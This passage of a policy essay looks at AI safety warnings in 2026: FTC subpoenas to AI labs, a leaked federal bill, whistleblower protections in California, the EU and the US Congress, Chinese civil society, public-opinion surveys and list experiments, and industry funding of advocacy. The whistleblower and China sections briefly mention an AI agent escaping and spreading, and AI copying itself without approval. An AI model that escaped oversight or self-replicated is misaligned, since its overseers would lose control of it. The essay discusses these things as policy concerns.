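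OpenAI replied that it was already strengthening the security of its test environments, expanding work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. Robinson's essay also appeared after OpenAI had shelved the model and after the White House accord, so it cannot have caused either. But it gives a reason why resignations may be more useful than internal complaints. Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes, and he concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside.

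### The subpoenas and the leaked bill

The FTC can force a company to hand over documents, which newspapers and former employees cannot do. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand was more than 50 pages long and also covered safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

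The FTC began the investigation in the summer, so Coxon and Robinson did not start it. The incidents themselves are a more likely cause. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) places the investigation in the context of scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* places it in the context of growing public concern. Both explanations fit the timing, but neither shows how the FTC made its decision. The investigation concerns consumer protection, so it may do little about dangers inside a laboratory that never reach customers.

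The leaked bill is the best evidence that publicity changed something. Anthropic had been circulating the text confidentially in Congress. Once Politico published it, safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the leaked bill, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

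Here the criticism was specific, and the company responded quickly, accepting that the wording was at fault. On 30 November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum standard, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. This suggests that the concession was more than a short-term response to criticism, though "most areas" is open to interpretation. The promise to rewrite concerned only the state laws. The critics were also able to object only because the bill had leaked.

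### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Coxon and Robinson spoke to the public, but whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report to the authorities or to their employer.

| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate |
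| EU whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learned of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in Congress in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | AI-related breaches of federal law, security vulnerabilities, and serious dangers to public safety, health or national security | Federal officials, Congress or the employer |

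California also requires large developers to let these employees report anonymously inside the company and to update them monthly on the company's response. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Coxon might not have qualified for this protection because he trained models. Robinson would have had a better claim because he worked on safety reports. But SB 53 would not have protected a post on X or an essay in The Atlantic.

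An older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to a government agency. But dangerous conduct in AI may be legal, so a researcher who thinks a company is training a model too fast may not be able to name a law it has broken.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, normally within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. This could help someone who knew an AI agent had escaped and feared it was still spreading. The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. But an engineer in San Francisco who used it would have trouble relying on European law if an American employer fired them.

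The proposed federal law would fill some of these gaps. It would cover employees in every state and in any role, let them complain to the Labor Department and then go to court, and entitle them to their old job and twice their lost pay. It would also stop companies from using contracts to remove these rights.

Neither the Californian nor the European protection for AI workers has yet produced a well-known case. That could mean people don't trust the reporting channels, or that the channels work without publicity. California's attorney general must start publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027, which should make it easier to tell which.

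The best-known successes came from the press. In May 2024, Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned if they broke their exit agreements by criticising the company. Altman apologised, and within about a week OpenAI was releasing former employees from the terms. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Changing a contract is much easier than making a model safe, but fewer people could have spoken out in 2026 if the contracts had not changed.

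Speaking to outsiders remains risky. Bot Mutiny says OpenAI has reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Nobody can say whether any of these laws would have protected them without knowing what they disclosed and to whom. Companies also have legitimate secrets, such as model weights and the details of unfixed flaws, and a law that protected every leak would make theft easier.

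### China's counterparts

People and organisations outside government try to influence AI policy in China, but they can do so only while the government tolerates them. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, advises developers and organises meetings between Chinese and foreign experts. Its clearest influence is on Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, which it helped to write. It doesn't campaign against the Chinese government as American groups do against theirs.

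Leading academics have more direct access to officials. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined Western scientists in a statement on red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Six months later, China's AI safety framework included the danger of self-copying AI. The statement may have influenced the framework, but many people were discussing the same danger.

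There is better evidence that experts changed China's rules on generative AI. The first draft, in April 2023, would have required companies to ensure that training data was true and accurate, which is nearly impossible with text from the internet. Legal scholars and companies criticised the draft, and the final version only required developers to take effective steps to improve the data. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) shows how academics, companies and journalists shape these rules before officials settle them.

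Sheehan also describes how public anger over a press report helped produce a binding national rule on AI in China. In September 2020, the Chinese magazine Renwu published a long investigation of how food-delivery algorithms set such tight deadlines that drivers broke traffic laws and risked their lives. Readers were outraged. The rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect 18 months later, require platforms to protect the pay and rest of workers they manage by algorithm. None of the American warnings of autumn 2026 had helped produce a binding national rule by early December.

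The same case shows the limits. Chen Guojiang, a driver who organised other drivers and criticised the platforms online, disappeared into police custody in February 2021 and spent almost a year there. Journalists could expose the companies' algorithms and officials could take up the cause, but the government treated a driver who built an independent organisation as a threat. Researchers who study loss of control over AI are probably safer, because the government shares their concern and they rarely mobilise the public. But they could not safely campaign against AI censorship or the surveillance of Uyghurs, or publicly blame China's leaders for an accident.

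The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings together universities and state-backed laboratories as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association's main job was to represent China in discussions abroad. It has helped Chinese experts take part in those discussions, but there is little sign that it can make a Chinese developer delay a model.

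Citizens in China can call state hotlines to report threats to the Ministry of State Security (12339) and illegal content to the internet regulator (12377). Users of generative AI services also have a right to complain to the authorities. These channels give officials information from millions of people and may work well against fraud or a chatbot that harms children. But the officials who receive a report decide whether anyone else hears about it.

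### Surveys of concern and trust

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, asked American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", including majorities of both parties, and 8% chose "too slowly". AP-NORC usually interviews a little over 1,000 people from a panel that NORC recruits at random from American addresses. This gives a margin of error of about four points, so the 56-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

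AP-NORC published its poll on 8 October, after a month of alarming news, but the concern was not new. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 and found that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The AP-NORC poll shows that politicians would have support for slowing AI down, but it doesn't show which law voters want, because people can think AI is moving too fast for different reasons, such as jobs, schools or extinction.

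The polling company Ipsos asks people in different countries whether products and services using AI make them nervous and, in a separate question, excited. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covered 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Asia and Latin America both include many democracies, so the split does not follow regime type.

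The largest study of trust had similar results. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries about their willingness to rely on AI systems and share information with them. Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI, including 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. The emerging economies included democracies such as Brazil and South Africa as well as China and Saudi Arabia. Income, recent economic growth and the age of the population could all explain the difference at least as well as the form of government.

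Both surveys recruit people online, which in poorer countries tends to produce samples that are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population. Such people may have more to gain from AI, so some of the enthusiasm outside rich countries may come from the sampling.

### List experiments and candour in China

In an authoritarian state, people may also hide what they think. A list experiment tries to get round this by letting them answer without revealing their view of the sensitive item. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. The groups should otherwise be alike, so:

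share who agree with the sensitive statement = average count with it − average count without it

If the averages are 2.7 and 2.1, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Nobody can tell how any one person answered, unless that person agrees with every statement or with none.

*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) used list experiments alongside direct questions. More than 90% of respondents expressed support for the Party when asked directly, but estimated support in the list experiments was between 50% and 70%. Carter and colleagues regard even this as an upper limit, because some people may not believe that the list hides their answers. They also estimated that fear of repression discourages about 40% of citizens from joining protests against the regime.

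The method is imprecise because the harmless statements add noise. With 1,000 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. For the direct question, which was put to all 2,000 people and produced 92% support, it would be about one point. Respondents may also lose count or give a low number to finish quickly. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, warned that this can make a politician look less popular than he is, even if nobody is afraid. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) combined the results of many list experiments in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* and found that the difference from direct questions was typically less than ten points. The difference in the Chinese study is unusually large, so its exact figures call for caution.

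The questions in these experiments were about the Party, not AI. Answering a question about chatbots is less dangerous, but a question about whether the government regulates AI well is close to a question about the government. In the 2024 edition of the Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. If the Chinese figure were too high by the 20 to 40 points that Carter and colleagues found for the Party, the true share would be between 43% and 63%, still above the American figure. Fear probably inflates the enthusiasm for AI that Chinese respondents report somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

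### Whether unearned trust is useful

Public trust helps a government persuade hospitals to adopt AI defences and citizens to follow instructions in an emergency. In the short term, it helps whether or not it is deserved. But people who trust a system too much stop checking it. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI.

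Untested trust can also collapse, as Chinese acceptance of zero-Covid did in late 2022. If citizens discovered that officials had hidden a serious AI accident, they might reject safe systems along with unsafe ones. A government with a sceptical public has to do more to persuade people, but it also hears more complaints while it can still fix problems.

Some of the Chinese public's trust in AI is earned. People in emerging economies also told Gillespie and colleagues that they had received more AI training and seen more benefits from it than people in rich countries. American distrust, meanwhile, can be poorly informed. A public that opposed every use of AI could stop hospitals from installing tools that find security flaws before attackers do. Trust is most useful for security when it rises and falls with the evidence, which requires people to hear about failures. A free press gives democracies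 an advantage there, even when its reporting initially makes citizens more anxious.

### Do warnings have any effect?

Warnings in open societies have had some real effect, although Gardels charges that they have had none. Publicity led Anthropic to promise changes to its bill and OpenAI to drop its exit terms. It also helped to stop an attempt in Congress to block states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. In July 2025, after objections from governors and attorneys general of both parties, child-safety groups and many others, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. California could then pass SB 53. Campaigners had powerful allies, so they can't claim all the credit, and the attempt to override state laws has since resumed.

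So far, however, he has been right about federal law. According to Kalniņa and Noyes in *Guarding Democracy in the Age of AI*, employees can blow the whistle, campaign groups can mobilise people, researchers can supply evidence and companies can build safer products. But only governments have the legal authority to stop someone who deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Anthropic can abandon its 14-day wait at any time, and its competitors were never required to adopt one.

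Three months is also too short to judge a legislature. Many Democrats told Solender in September that they would act in 2027 if they won control of either chamber. On 25 November, senior Democrats demanded new restrictions after Axios reported on safety alarms inside AI companies, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026). Lotz wrote five days later that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift. The warnings of 2026 will deserve part of the credit if the new Congress passes a law with binding tests, but Gardels's case will be much stronger if it doesn't.

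### Company money and independent voices

Outside pressure on AI companies is less useful if the companies fund it. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stricter rules. Voters may hear both sides of the argument mostly from people with a stake in AI companies.

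Donors can influence research groups more subtly, without issuing instructions. A group that hopes for another grant may soften its criticism of a company linked to its donor, or criticise a competitor instead. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic. Anthropic's founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and some of it will probably go to organisations that study AI risk.

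Companies can also make criticism expensive. During its legal dispute with Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profit organisations, including Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. That is a fair question in a lawsuit, but a group with a handful of staff can spend much of its budget responding to a subpoena.

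There is no good evidence that money has silenced the field. Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's bill even though many of them share the company's concerns and some may depend on its investors. Geo News also reports that Joe Benton, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, and Josh Engels, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, have joined METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities. Karpf expected evaluators to move in the other direction, to jobs at Anthropic. Public funding would make independent evaluators less dependent on AI wealth, provided that officials could not withdraw it after an embarrassing report.
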